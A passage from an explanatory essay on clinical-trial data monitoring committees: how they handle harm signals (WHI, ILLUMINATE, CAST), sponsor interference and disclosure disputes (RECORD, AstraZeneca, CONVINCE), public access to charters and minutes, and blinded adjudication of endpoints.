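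The committee had noticed this in 1998, after HERS reported an early excess of heart disease, and asked for unweighted figures as well. Anderson and colleagues defend the change because it was based partly on outside evidence and protected patients. The committee turned down proposals to redefine the outcomes. Those proposals were based mainly on the trial's own results and would have raised the risk of a false finding.

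In 2000 and again in 2001, the committee also recommended that the investigators warn participants about heart attacks, strokes and clots while the trial continued. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007) describes the early cardiovascular harm as "surprising" and says the committee deliberated about it for several years. The committee had a reason to wait, since an early excess of such harm in HERS had faded.

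When the breast cancer result crossed its limit, the statisticians ran an unscheduled analysis with two more months of data. The z-statistic weakened to −2.92 but stayed past the limit. On 31 May 2002, the committee unanimously recommended stopping the trial about three years early, and the institute's director accepted the recommendation at the meeting.

A parallel trial of oestrogen alone, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, was stopped before any disease had crossed its limit. In late 2003 there were 144 strokes on the hormone and 106 on placebo, which was close to the limit, while 623 women in each group had an event counted in the global index. The committee could not agree on a recommendation. The institute asked a separate committee to review the results, then stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and because a heart benefit no longer seemed likely. The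 index had not settled the question, partly because it counts a hip fracture and a fatal stroke equally. The statisticians had considered weighting diseases by severity but could not agree on the weights.

### ILLUMINATE

ILLUMINATE had a much simpler rule. The trial tested Pfizer's torcetrapib, which raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and which the company hoped would prevent heart attacks. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), 7,533 patients were assigned to torcetrapib plus the statin atorvastatin and 7,534 to atorvastatin plus placebo, with a planned average follow-up of four and a half years.

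The DMC reviewed major events every month. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reported that on 1 December 2006 the committee saw 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 without it. Those counts give a z of about 2.7, or p = 0.007, which crossed the trial's preset harm limit of p = 0.01 for mortality. With about a third of the planned follow-up done, an O'Brien–Fleming limit for benefit would have required a z of about 3.5. The committee recommended stopping, and the next day Pfizer announced that it was ending the drug's development.

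Philip Barter, one of the investigators, told Healio (2007) that the news surprised them, since only the committee had seen the unblinded safety data. The investigators could expect to see the drug's effect on cholesterol, which was excellent. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, reported that HDL rose by 72% and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, fell by 25%. The hazard ratio was 1.58 for death (95% interval 1.14 to 2.19) and 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (1.09 to 1.44). The final results supported the decision to stop, although the interval for death was so wide that the trial could establish little about the size of the danger.

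### Judging harm without the benefits

A DMC that sees only safety data cannot tell whether a harm is worth tolerating. With 60 major bleeds on the drug and 30 on control, most committees would want to continue the trial if 80 patients had died on the drug and 120 on control, but not if 100 had died in each group.

If the hormones in the Women's Health Initiative had clearly prevented heart disease, the committee would have had a hard time weighing that benefit against the extra breast cancers. But heart disease was also trending toward harm, so the only remaining benefits were fewer fractures and colorectal cancers. The FDA therefore wants sponsors to give the committee enough data to weigh benefit against risk, even in a safety review. In a trial that counts deaths or heart attacks, the efficacy endpoint also measures safety, so withholding it could hide the most serious harm.

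### Harms nobody listed

Separate limits work only for harms that someone has thought of. The pilot study for CAST had found no major toxicity. Torcetrapib unexpectedly raised blood pressure and disturbed the balance of salts in the blood, and Barter and colleagues could not establish how it killed people.

A limit on deaths from any cause avoids this problem, because no one has to guess the mechanism. It worked in ILLUMINATE, where the patients were at high risk and the harm was lethal. It would have failed in the hormone trial, where 2.5% of women in each group had died by the time breast cancer crossed its limit. That trial's plan included "death from other causes" to catch unforeseen harms, but there were 152 such deaths on hormones and 153 on placebo.

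For harms that are neither listed nor fatal, the committee has to look for anything unusual in tables of adverse events. The more it reads, the more oddities it will find by chance, especially in subgroups. In a trial of ketanserin for poor circulation in the legs, the committee noticed 35 deaths on the drug and 15 on placebo among patients who also took diuretics that lower potassium, with no such excess in other patients. It stopped the trial only for patients taking those diuretics. DeMets and colleagues would act on a subgroup like this only in the most exceptional circumstances, and they recommend first testing whether it really differs from the remaining patients.

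A committee can also check a suspicion of harm by waiting for new events, since these cannot have prompted the suspicion. In the three months after CAST-II's committee became worried about the moricizine run-in, there were three more sudden deaths, all on the drug. If moricizine had been harmless, all three would have been on the drug about one time in eight, so the new deaths only modestly strengthened the case against it, and waiting for them left patients exposed to the drug for another three months.

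## What happens when the committee makes a recommendation

Pfizer ended torcetrapib's development the day after the ILLUMINATE trial's committee recommended stopping, but no rule required it to follow the recommendation. The FDA states in its 2024 draft guidance that the sponsor decides whether to act on a DMC's recommendations.

### What a committee can recommend

By far the most common recommendation is to continue the trial as designed. A committee can also recommend stopping the trial, suspending enrolment or treatment until it resolves an uncertainty, or continuing with changes. Safety changes might include excluding the patients at highest risk, lowering the dose, or dropping one of several treatment groups. The committee can also ask the sponsor to tell participants about a new risk and let them decide again whether to stay.

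The sponsor can't judge such advice without knowing something about the results. The FDA wants the committee to release only the minimum data needed for the decision, with a clear rationale. It prefers that the committee do this both in writing and in a conversation where the sponsor can ask questions. Suppose the extra strokes in the heart pill trial were nearly all in patients over 75, and the committee recommended taking those patients off the pill. The sponsor would need the stroke counts for that age group, and probably the heart attack counts, but not the results for younger patients.

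The FDA also suggests that sponsors limit who sees these figures until they have decided whether to follow the recommendation. If the sponsor rejects it, the trial continues, and anyone who saw the figures knows part of the interim result. This is a bigger problem when the committee recommends stopping the trial, because the sponsor then needs to see most of the evidence on benefit and harm. If the sponsor reviews that evidence and decides to continue, it has damaged its own trial somewhat, even if the decision was right.

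When a committee recommends stopping a trial for benefit, the FDA invites the sponsor to discuss the recommendation with the agency before stopping, because the trial may not yet have enough data on how long the benefit lasts or on important groups of patients.

### Who has to be told

US regulations attach duties to what the sponsor concludes and does after receiving the advice. The main ones for drug trials are these:

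| Situation | What the sponsor has to do |
|---|---|
| The advice rests on a higher rate of serious, unexpected adverse events | Investigate, and report to the FDA and all investigators if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug is the cause |
| The sponsor wants to change the protocol | Submit the change to the FDA and have the ethics boards approve it first |
| Participants are in immediate danger | Make the change at once and notify the FDA and the ethics boards afterwards |
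| The sponsor stops the trial for safety | Tell the FDA promptly |
| The advice concerns adverse events that are not serious | Nothing specific, but the FDA asks to be told |

The last row includes significant safety concerns as well as minor complaints. The FDA's examples are committee recommendations to lower a dose because of toxicity or to warn participants about a newly recognised safety concern. The agency recommends that sponsors forward every safety recommendation, whether or not the events behind it count as serious.

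The weakness of this duty is that it depends on the sponsor's own judgment. If the sponsor investigates an excess of strokes and concludes that the pill did not cause it, it does not have to report the excess as a suspected reaction. The FDA only recommends that the sponsor tell it what the committee advised. Even the strictest rule, which requires a sponsor to stop the trials concerned within five working days, applies only when the sponsor itself determines that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk. The FDA can halt a trial by imposing a clinical hold if it knows of a reason to.

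### What gives the advice force

Committee members say that sponsors rarely reject their advice. One good reason not to is that the FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial, so a company that ignored a warning would be seeking approval from an agency that could read it. This matters less to a company that has given up on the drug.

Rejecting a recommendation is also legally risky for the company. If an injured patient sues, a letter in which the company's own experts told it to stop would be very strong evidence against it.

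Members can resign, too, and under a proper charter the FDA ought to hear if half a committee resigns. But a member who resigns usually can't explain why in public. Members typically sign confidentiality agreements that last well beyond the end of the trial, according to Fleming and colleagues, who ask what members should do if they believe a sponsor has misinformed participants or the public, or withheld important information from them. Such cases are rare, but they have led people to consider some form of mediation between committees and sponsors.

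These pressures mostly work against a sponsor that openly rejects advice. The best-documented disputes took other forms.

### A funder in the room

In the Women's Health Initiative, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute could influence the committee's advice before the committee gave it. As described earlier, institute staff sat in on the committee's discussions and at times pressed it on what to recommend. Ellenberg cites a 2009 paper on the institute's monitoring that treated such involvement as normal procedure. When the institute was unhappy with a recommendation, it worked with the committee on a revision the institute would accept.

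A committee may ask for something impractical, and a conversation with the funder may produce a better version of the same advice. But the record then contains only the version the funder accepted, so later readers can't tell that the two disagreed, as they could if the funder had openly rejected the original recommendation.

The institute could also act without the committee's agreement. When the committee was split over the oestrogen-only trial, NIH made the decision. On 2 March 2004 it told the women to stop taking their pills, according to *Women's Health Initiative (WHI)*, an archived government page. That seems a legitimate use of a sponsor's authority, since somebody had to decide. The earlier pressure is harder to defend because it interfered with the committee's advice.

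Another NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), was stricter. Ellenberg reports that NIAID excluded any staff with a scientific role in a study from monitoring its interim results.

### Trials ended for money or policy

A sponsor can also stop a trial that its committee would have let continue. The CONVINCE trial, with more than 16,000 participants, was meant to show that a slow-release form of the blood pressure drug verapamil was about as good as two older, cheaper drugs at preventing heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The sponsor closed the trial two years early for commercial reasons, without having seen the results by treatment group.

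Black, Elliott and colleagues published the available results in *JAMA* in 2003. Patients on verapamil had 364 events and those on the older drugs had 365, for a hazard ratio of 1.02. The 95% interval, 0.88 to 1.18, was too wide to establish that the treatments were equivalent. With twice as many events and the same ratio, it would have been roughly 0.92 to 1.13. Serious bleeding was also more common on verapamil, with 118 cases against 79, and a longer trial could have confirmed or refuted this difference. In an accompanying editorial, Psaty and Rennie called the closure a broken pact with researchers and patients.

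Because the sponsor was blinded, closing the trial did not bias the result in favour of its drug. But it meant that thousands of people had accepted risks and inconvenience for a trial that could no longer answer its question. A DMC can't remedy this because it can't pay for a trial.

Protocols often let the sponsor stop a trial, as the *Lancet* trials described earlier show. Even among 12 company-funded trials that looked independent of the company, Lundh and colleagues found one protocol that let the company stop the trial and another that required the investigators to consult the company before stopping.

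Public funders have recently done the same thing on a much larger scale. When the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025, stop-work orders reached trials that were already treating volunteers, including women in South Africa testing a vaginal ring designed to prevent HIV and pregnancy. NIH also cancelled many research grants that year. Patel, Liu and Jena found that 383 of about 11,000 NIH-funded clinical trials lost a grant between the end of February and mid-August 2025. More than 74,000 people had enrolled in the affected trials. Losing a grant doesn't always end a trial, and some of these had already finished. But the cancellations resulted from changes in government policy, not from interim results.

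Stopping a trial abruptly can be unsafe for participants. Staff still have to remove devices, taper drugs or watch for late side effects, and they may have just lost their salaries.

### AstraZeneca's announcement

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that in its American COVID-19 vaccine trial of about 32,000 participants, the rate of symptomatic disease was 79% lower in the vaccine group than in the placebo group. Within a day, NIAID disclosed that the trial's monitoring board was concerned that the company might have used outdated information and given an incomplete view of the results. Newspapers then obtained the board's letter, in which it wrote that the reduction was between 69% and 74% in more recent data.

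| Date | Cases counted | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2021, interim analysis | 141 | 79% |
| 25 March 2021, primary analysis | 190 | 76% |
| September 2021, published report | 203 | 74% |

AstraZeneca correctly said in its defence that the first figure came from a planned interim analysis with a cut-off of 17 February. The later estimate of 76% was not very different, given its 95% interval of 68% to 82%. But the board objected to the choice of figures. Because the trial's two groups were in a ratio of two to one, readers can use the announcements to estimate efficacy in the newer data. The 49 cases added between the announcements imply an efficacy of only about two-thirds. If a company knew the estimate was falling and published the older one anyway, it misled people, even though the number was correctly calculated. How much AstraZeneca's executives knew on 22 March is less clear.

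The board prevailed unusually quickly because NIAID had convened it to oversee several federally backed vaccine trials. The board could therefore take its objection to NIAID as well as to the company, and NIAID was willing to go public in the middle of the night. Members whose only contract was with AstraZeneca would have faced the problem that Fleming and colleagues describe, in which a confidentiality agreement keeps members from publicly correcting a misleading press release.

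### "Don't Mess with the DSMB"

The most direct accusation of interference came in *Don't Mess with the DSMB*, an editorial by the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a colleague (Drazen and Wood, 2010). According to the summary published by NEJM (2010), they accused company sponsors of interfering with the independence and authority of the boards in three trials, RECORD, SHARP and IMPROVE-IT. Soltan (2010) reproduces the central complaint in a blog post, *In the interest of thoroughness…*, that a company "decided to unblind aspects of trial data" instead of leaving the matter to the board.

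RECORD was GlaxoSmithKline's trial of whether its diabetes drug rosiglitazone harmed the heart. *Setting the RECORD Straight* (Nissen, 2010) describes what happened to the trial, using company e-mails released by a US Senate committee. In May 2007, Nissen and a co-author submitted a paper reporting that rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attack by 43% across 42 other trials. A reviewer improperly faxed the manuscript to the company. With annual sales of more than $3 billion at stake, the company decided to unblind RECORD less than two-thirds of the way through its planned six years and publish the results so far.

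The trial's academic steering committee agreed to publication, believing the decision was its own and not knowing that the company had already unblinded the data. An official had written on 24 May that if the committee objected, the company would inform it "that a decision has been made, live with it". The interim report gave a hazard ratio of 1.11, based on too few events to establish whether the drug was safe.

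Nissen suspects that the company knew even earlier. On 10 May, four days before the company says the unblinding took place, its executives visited him. He secretly recorded one of them asking him to suppose that RECORD finished tomorrow with a ratio of 1.12. This is suggestive, but someone might also invent a number like 1.12 to illustrate a small increase in risk. Nissen was a party to the dispute, though the e-mails he quotes don't depend on his interpretation.

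SHARP and IMPROVE-IT both tested ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug, in combination with a statin. In 2008, after another ezetimibe trial reported an unexpected excess of cancers, researchers at Oxford, which ran SHARP, analysed the cancer data from the two unfinished trials. They found 313 cancers on ezetimibe and 326 without it. This analysis was easier to defend than RECORD's interim publication, because many people were taking the drug and wanted to know whether it caused cancer, and because it did not include the trials' main heart results. Drazen's own journal published it, as it had published RECORD's interim results.

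Even so, both sponsors could have asked their committees. A committee that already has the comparative data can read an alarming outside report and advise whether to continue, without disclosing the numbers. The FDA now describes several versions of this in its draft. The sponsor can bring outside data to the committee, the agency can ask to meet the committee, and the committees of closely related trials can share confidential results when a safety problem appears in one of them. Asking the committees would have been slower and less reassuring to the public than publishing a table, which is probably why a company under pressure prefers to publish.

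### Should the advice be binding?

Drazen and Wood responded by proposing to change how boards are set up, paid and required to report, with a public body choosing the members. Another possible remedy is to make the committee's recommendations binding. The committee has seen the results and has no stake in the product, and participants may well have enrolled on the understanding that someone independent was watching. Binding power would also solve the problem of what to tell the sponsor, because the sponsor would not need comparative data to consider a change that the committee could order by itself.

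The first argument for limiting the committee to advice is that US regulations make the sponsor responsible for the trial. A committee that took over the trial's most important decision would presumably take on some of the liability. Members already worry about lawsuits when they only advise. Many would refuse to serve if the legal risk were greater, and there are already few experienced people to choose from.

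Sponsors also have information that committees lack. A DMC usually sees one trial, while the sponsor may know of animal studies, other trials of the same drug, or a manufacturing fault that explains a cluster of reactions. This argument for leaving the final decision to the sponsor is weaker for safety, because the sponsor can give the committee that information in an open session. It is stronger for stopping early for benefit. A committee that could force a trial to end on a good result might leave the sponsor without the safety data that the FDA requires, and patients without an approved drug.

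But a binding power to stop trials would not have helped in any of these disputes, because none involved a sponsor that insisted on continuing against its committee's advice. The heart institute pressed its committee before it had made a recommendation. CONVINCE's sponsor wanted to stop, and no committee can order a company to keep funding a trial. AstraZeneca's monitoring board objected to a press release, and in RECORD the company took the data without waiting for advice.

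Letting committees report directly to the FDA would be more useful than letting them halt trials, and the sponsor would give up less control. If committees sent their safety recommendations to the FDA and the sponsor at the same time, the sponsor would still decide whether to follow them, but it could no longer keep them from the FDA. The FDA can already halt a trial, so the committee would not need that power. The main risks are that members would write more cautiously and that FDA staff would learn interim results they are better off not knowing, which is a reason to limit the copies to recommendations about harm.

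## What the public learns about charters, meetings and recommendations

Patients, doctors and other researchers would not necessarily see a DMC's safety recommendations even if the committee sent them straight to the FDA. A committee's records are its charter, the minutes and reports of its closed sessions, and its recommendations. A sponsor could publish the charter on the first day of a trial without revealing any results, but publishing the closed minutes before the end would unblind the trial.

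### Who can obtain each record

| Record | Who usually holds it | Who can obtain it during the trial | Who can obtain it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Sponsor and committee | The FDA on request, and the public if the sponsor publishes it | The same, and sometimes parties to a lawsuit |
| Closed minutes and reports | Committee or the independent statistician's group | Committee and independent statistician | The FDA on request |
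| Recommendation | Sponsor and committee | Investigators, ethics boards and the FDA, usually through the sponsor | Readers of the trial's results, if the authors mention it |

Official rules mostly give access to inspectors rather than the public. Under the FDA's 2024 draft, the committee should write down its recommendation and reasons in a form that the sponsor can review and then circulate, as appropriate, to ethics boards, the agency and other interested parties. The draft does not call for sponsors to publish the charter, meeting records or recommendations. Under ICH's guideline, a committee's procedures, minutes and the material it receives are "essential records", which sponsors must keep and show to regulators, monitors and auditors on request. Because some of those monitors and auditors work for the sponsor, the guideline advises care in sharing records that could break the blinding.

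Reporting standards give outside readers more information, especially at the start of a trial. Under SPIRIT 2025, the guide to protocols by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, a protocol should describe the DMC's membership, role, conflicts of interest and independence from the sponsor and funder, and state where to find the charter. If there is no DMC, the protocol should give the reason. It should also state who will see interim results and who makes the final decision to stop the trial.

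The matching standard for the finished trial requires much less. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents a 30-item checklist for papers that report results. Authors should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines and, if relevant, why the trial ended, and should disclose their own conflicts of interest. The checklist has no item on the DMC's members, charter or recommendations, so a paper could satisfy every item without mentioning that the trial had a committee.

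A reader can consult the protocol, since CONSORT also requires authors to state where it is available. But a protocol describes a plan, so it can't show, for example, that two committee members resigned in the second year or that the sponsor rejected the committee's advice.

Registries add very little. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public database of trials, has an optional yes-or-no field where sponsors can report whether a trial has a DMC. A "yes" does not identify the members or show what they advised. *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Machado, Mainoli and colleagues, 2023) used registry records to study how often children's trials report having a DMC.

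### What published trials disclose

In *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (2008), Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues searched eight leading journals for randomised trials published between June 2000 and May 2005. Of 1,772 trials, 470 (27%) reported a DMC, and another 116 reported an interim analysis without mentioning a DMC. The share reporting an interim analysis ranged from 10% in the *BMJ* to 58% in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Approaches to interim analysis of cancer randomised clinical trials*, the DAMOCLES study had similarly found that about a quarter of main trial reports mention a DMC.

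These figures don't separate trials that had no committee from trials whose authors didn't mention one. Some authors probably did leave theirs out. In the Swiss, German and Canadian protocols described earlier, which date from about the same period, 29% planned a DMC. Leading journals favour large trials of serious diseases, which are more likely to have a committee, so their share should be higher than that, not 27%. It is more troubling that 46% of the 764 trials that counted deaths as an endpoint reported no interim analysis at all.

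A mention may also tell the reader very little. Fernandes, van der Lee and Offringa (2009), in *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles*, examined trials that included children, published in eight journals from 2005 to 2007. Of 648 trials, 89 (14%) reported a DMC. This is what those 89 papers disclosed about it:

| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Members' names | 75% |
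| Outcomes the committee monitored | 56% |
| Whether members were independent of industry sponsors | 37% |
| Members' affiliations | 28% |
| Whether the committee was blinded to the main outcome | 28% |
| Whether it had stopping guidelines set in advance | 26% |

None of the papers reported everything Fernandes and colleagues looked for. The papers used 16 different names for the committee, and in some it was unclear whether the group was a DMC. Members' names are useful because readers can search for their ties to the company, but a common surname with no affiliation may not be enough to identify someone.

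Reporting was no better in trials that had stopped early. Of 32 such trials, 22 reported no stopping guidelines set in advance, and five gave no clear reason for stopping. Readers need this information most for these trials, because stopping early for benefit tends to exaggerate the benefit.

Much of the missing detail probably existed before the trials began. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a survey of Italian cancer trials from 2000 to 2005, in which 94% of the 86 protocols that planned an interim analysis of efficacy described the statistical approach. Among the published papers on children's trials that mentioned an interim analysis, only 53% described the approach. The comparison is rough because the samples cover different diseases. Both samples are also old, and authors may disclose more now that journals can post long appendices online.

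### What a single sentence can reveal

Even a brief account of a committee's advice can help outsiders find problems. Tharmanathan and colleagues identified 28 trials, with 79,396 participants, in which changes made after a look at interim data could have biased the results. One was CAPRICORN, which tested the beta-blocker carvedilol in patients whose hearts had weakened after a heart attack.

CAPRICORN's primary endpoint was originally death from any cause. According to the published results, the DMC noted that fewer patients were dying than the investigators had predicted, so the trial could not be completed as planned. The steering committee therefore added a second primary endpoint, death or admission to hospital for cardiovascular disease, and divided the trial's 5% false-positive allowance between the two, giving 4.5 percentage points to the new endpoint and 0.5 to deaths alone. The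 final p-values were 0.30 for the new endpoint and 0.03 for deaths. Neither met its threshold for significance, although the result for deaths would have been significant under the original plan.

Tharmanathan and colleagues suspect that the change was an attempt to obtain a positive result. It could also be innocent, since a steering committee is allowed to act on a pooled death rate. The important question is whether the DMC also revealed how the two groups compared. Readers can ask this because the committee's advice was disclosed, but to answer it they would need the committee's minutes and its messages to the steering committee.

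### How hard it is to get a charter

A charter can be judged without seeing patient data, yet Eckstein and colleagues had great difficulty collecting the 13 they studied. They asked for the charters of 18 Covid-19 trials published in leading journals and received four. They then found nine more trials with a protocol and a statistical plan posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, and one investigator supplied a charter. Five others were supplements to published papers, and the last three came from a legal database because lawyers had obtained them in lawsuits.

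Five charters from 27 trials is a low yield, but it does not measure how many charters are public. Most of the trials were of infectious diseases, and investigators may have been too busy to reply.

The charters also restrict what the public can learn later. All 13 keep the committee's deliberations confidential. One, from a publicly funded British trial in dengue patients, also forbids members to announce their recommendations or the sponsor's final decision. If the committee and the sponsor cannot agree, the members may disband, but they still could not tell the public what they had advised.

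### Should closed minutes stay closed after the trial?

The strongest reason for secrecy is that it lets members speak freely. A cardiologist who believes in March that an excess of strokes is probably due to chance might not say so if the minutes would be public, because the opinion could look foolish by September. Members might also agree to put almost nothing in the minutes, which would leave even the FDA with a poorer record.

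The Women's Health Initiative offers a partial test. In 2007, five years after the trial of oestrogen plus progestin stopped, Wittes and 11 co-authors published an account of the monitoring board's experience, including its long deliberations over early cardiovascular harm. Outsiders also know about the heart institute's pressure on the board largely because Wittes and others described it in print. So a board can explain a disputed decision in public and even criticise its sponsor. But they wrote together, knew how the trial had ended, and chose what to include. Their willingness to publish is weak evidence of how members would talk if they expected strangers to read what each had said at the time.

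Publishing minutes could also expose committee members to lawsuits. Suppose the minutes of the heart pill trial showed that the committee had noticed the extra strokes and decided to wait six months. A patient who had a stroke during those months would have a strong reason to sue, even if waiting had been sensible. Secrecy gives members limited protection, because a court can order the release of documents once someone has sued. It mainly keeps injured people from learning that they might have a case, which is hard to defend to the patients a DMC exists to protect. Indemnity would protect the members without hiding this information from patients.

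Sponsors may also want to keep minutes secret because related trials are still running. But once a trial's final results are public, its minutes usually add little that could unblind another trial, unless the committee has seen confidential results from elsewhere. In that case, the sensitive passages could be removed, or the minutes could be held back until the last related trial had finished. Only one of the 13 charters expressly allowed committees to share interim data with similar trials, and it came from a large Covid-19 trial that tested many treatments.

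The argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot check whether a committee was independent or followed its rules. One of the charters that surfaced through litigation, for the DMC of a company's breast cancer trial, limited members to masked data. It had no provision for them to ask which group was on the drug, although CAST's committee had been able to ask. Members who cannot find out may see that one group is doing worse without knowing whether the drug is helping or harming. Someone who read only that "an independent committee monitored the trial" would have had no reason to suspect this restriction.

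A critic cannot tell from the charter whether the restriction harmed anyone, and would need the closed reports and minutes to find out. Lawsuits are an unreliable source of evidence because they bring out documents only from trials that ended in a dispute, and only the documents the lawyers wanted.

### Publishing in stages

Sponsors could publish the charter at the start of a trial, the recommendations when it ends, and some version of the closed minutes later. A few trials already publish the charter at the start. The investigators in STOP-COPD, which Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite as an example of good reporting, promised to put the charter on the trial's website once patients began to enrol. Eckstein and colleagues found the charters of five trials in journal supplements. Releasing a charter with a publication still lets readers compare the rules with what happened.

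One drawback of publishing a charter early is that outsiders can use it to estimate interim results. Suppose the heart pill trial's charter provides for a single look halfway through, with an O'Brien–Fleming limit of 2.80 for benefit and a futility rule that stops the trial if its chance of success on the current trend is below 20%. If the sponsor then announces that the trial will continue, an investor who knows that 460 patients have had an event can work out that z is between about 0.97 and 2.80 and the hazard ratio is between roughly 0.77 and 0.91, provided the committee followed its rules.

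The sponsor knows the rules and can make this calculation whether or not the charter is public, so publication mainly lets investors, rivals and doctors make it too. Withholding the futility threshold until the end of the trial would prevent this, but only if the sponsor also left it out of the public protocol, which should explain the stopping guidelines under SPIRIT. The rest of the charter, including the rules on membership, conflicts and access to data, reveals nothing about the results.

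At the end of the trial, the sponsor could easily publish a list of the committee's meetings, with the date of each, what the committee advised and what the sponsor did in response. The committee could check the list. Two of the 13 charters already give members a role after the trial. One lets them comment on the results paper and the other on the submission to the regulator. Eight mention no such role. A committee that can read the paper before publication has a chance to correct a misleading account of its advice, and would not need to go public as AstraZeneca's board did.

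Minutes of closed meetings are harder to make public. The nearest precedents among the trials described earlier are the published accounts of the Women's Health Initiative and CAST, both of which are narratives that insiders wrote afterwards. A more cautious option would be to give the minutes to a medical journal in confidence. Editors could request them with the charter, as *The Lancet* already does with protocols, and have a statistician compare them with the paper. ICH's guideline already requires sponsors to keep these records, so no new ones would be needed. Confidential review would not cover trials that never reach a journal, and the public would have to trust the editors, but committee members could still speak freely.

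Eckstein and colleagues want authorities to require or reward public access to charters. Three of them had already argued for greater transparency in a 2023 commentary, so they were not neutral when they began, but their difficulty in getting charters supports the proposal. ClinicalTrials.gov would be an obvious place to start, since sponsors already post protocols and statistical plans there. The registry could ask sponsors that report having a DMC to post its charter too.

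## How blinded adjudication of endpoints works

Adjudication committees have charters too. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) contains the charter and procedures for the Duke Clinical Research Institute's re-review of the deaths, heart attacks and strokes in RECORD, the rosiglitazone trial. The re-review began years after the trial ended, but most of its steps are the same as in a trial that is still running.

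### One suspected heart attack

Suppose the heart pill trial is open-label and compares the pill with no pill. A 67-year-old woman taking the pill goes to hospital with chest pain. A blood test shows slightly raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Her electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is hard to read.

If hospital staff think a patient had a heart attack, they fill in an endpoint form, which starts the review. If they record only "chest pain" as an adverse event, someone else has to notice that it may have been a heart attack. Duke ran a program that searched the RECORD trial's database for suspicious terms, and experienced coordinators also read the paper documents. The program flagged 2,052 possible heart attacks, many of them duplicates, and the coordinators found 49 more.

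Staff then assemble the woman's file. For a newly found heart attack, Duke wanted the discharge summary, the blood results, and three ECGs, one of them from before the event. Someone also has to remove her name and anything that reveals her treatment. In the re-review, the sponsor, GlaxoSmithKline, did this before sending the files, and Duke's staff checked them and removed more where necessary. They also removed the names of other diabetes drugs, since these could have revealed the patient's treatment group.

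Two physicians now classify the event separately, using a written definition. RECORD's original definition of a heart attack required a hospital admission, a raised level of troponin or another heart marker, and either typical symptoms or new changes on the ECG. If the emergency department sent the woman home after six hours, her event would not meet that definition. It could still meet the FDA's newer definition, which Duke also applied, because that one doesn't require an admission. The newer definition also includes "silent" heart attacks that only later tests reveal.

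If the two physicians agree, their answer is final. If they disagreed at Duke, a committee of at least three decided by consensus. Other studies have different tie-breakers:

- In *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, a third cardiologist reviewed disputed heart cases, and a panel met if that didn't settle them.
- In *Validity of Danish register diagnoses of myocardial infarction and stroke*, disputed files went to all four committee members.
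- Under the protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the two reviewers discuss each case and the chair decides if they can't agree.

Discussing every case is quicker, but a confident reviewer may talk the other one round, and then nobody learns that the case was doubtful.

If each physician misjudges 10% of files and their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers with a third to break ties will misjudge 2.8%. The real improvement is smaller because physicians tend to misjudge the same confusing files. Duke checked its work by having physicians re-review a random sample without knowing the original answers. They changed the classification of one of 100 heart attacks and strokes, and the recorded cause of two of 25 deaths.

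### Which events the reviewers see

Some trials have no central review and count the events that hospitals report. GLOBAL LEADERS, an open-label trial, did this until researchers added a committee review for some of its patients, described in *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY* (2021). The researchers sent the committee potential events that the hospitals had not reported, along with those they had.

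| Arrangement | Errors that central reviewers can correct |
|---|---|
| Hospitals' reports only | None |
| Central review of reported endpoints only ("positives") | False events |
| Central review of all reported and suspected events | False events, and missed events that left a trace in the data |
| Central review of every participant | Most errors, if the records are complete |

Reviewing every participant is practical when a trial measures the outcome once for everyone, such as disability three months after a stroke. It would be wasteful in a trial where 95% of patients have no event. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) cites estimates of adjudication costs for nine trials, ranging from about £2,700 to £136,000 per trial.

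The cheaper option of reviewing only positives can miss many events. In ASCEND, a British trial of aspirin and fish oil in people with diabetes, participants reported events by post. According to *Comparison of the Accuracy and Completeness of Records of Serious Vascular Events*, adjudicators confirmed 363 of 494 reported heart attacks. They also found 86 heart attacks among 968 hospital admissions for angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart). A committee that reviewed only reported heart attacks would have missed those 86, about a fifth of the 449 found in the two groups.

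### Scans in cancer trials

Many cancer trials use tumour progression as an endpoint and judge it from a series of scans. In an independent central review, radiologists read the scans without knowing the treatment or what the patient's own doctor concluded. Usually two read each set and a third settles disagreements. Under the commonly used RECIST criteria, a cancer has progressed if the combined diameter of selected tumours has grown by at least 20%, and at least 5 mm, from its smallest value, or if a new tumour has appeared.

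Small differences in measurement can change whether a cancer is judged to have progressed. If the smallest total was 50 mm, a new total of 61 mm measured by the hospital's radiologist counts as progression, but a central radiologist's total of 58 mm does not.

Central review of scans can be biased by missing scans, a problem that central review of heart attacks mostly avoids. A doctor who sees progression can't wait for the central reading and will usually change the patient's treatment. The trial's scans may then stop, leaving the central radiologists without a later scan on which they might have seen progression. If doctors in an open-label trial are quicker to declare progression in the control group, more of the missing scans will come from that group, and the central result will be biased even though its readers were blind.

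### How bias gets past blinded reviewers

A committee can classify only the events it receives. In an open-label trial, a doctor who trusts the new pill may reassure a patient with chest pain and not order a troponin test, so there is no evidence of a heart attack to send the committee.

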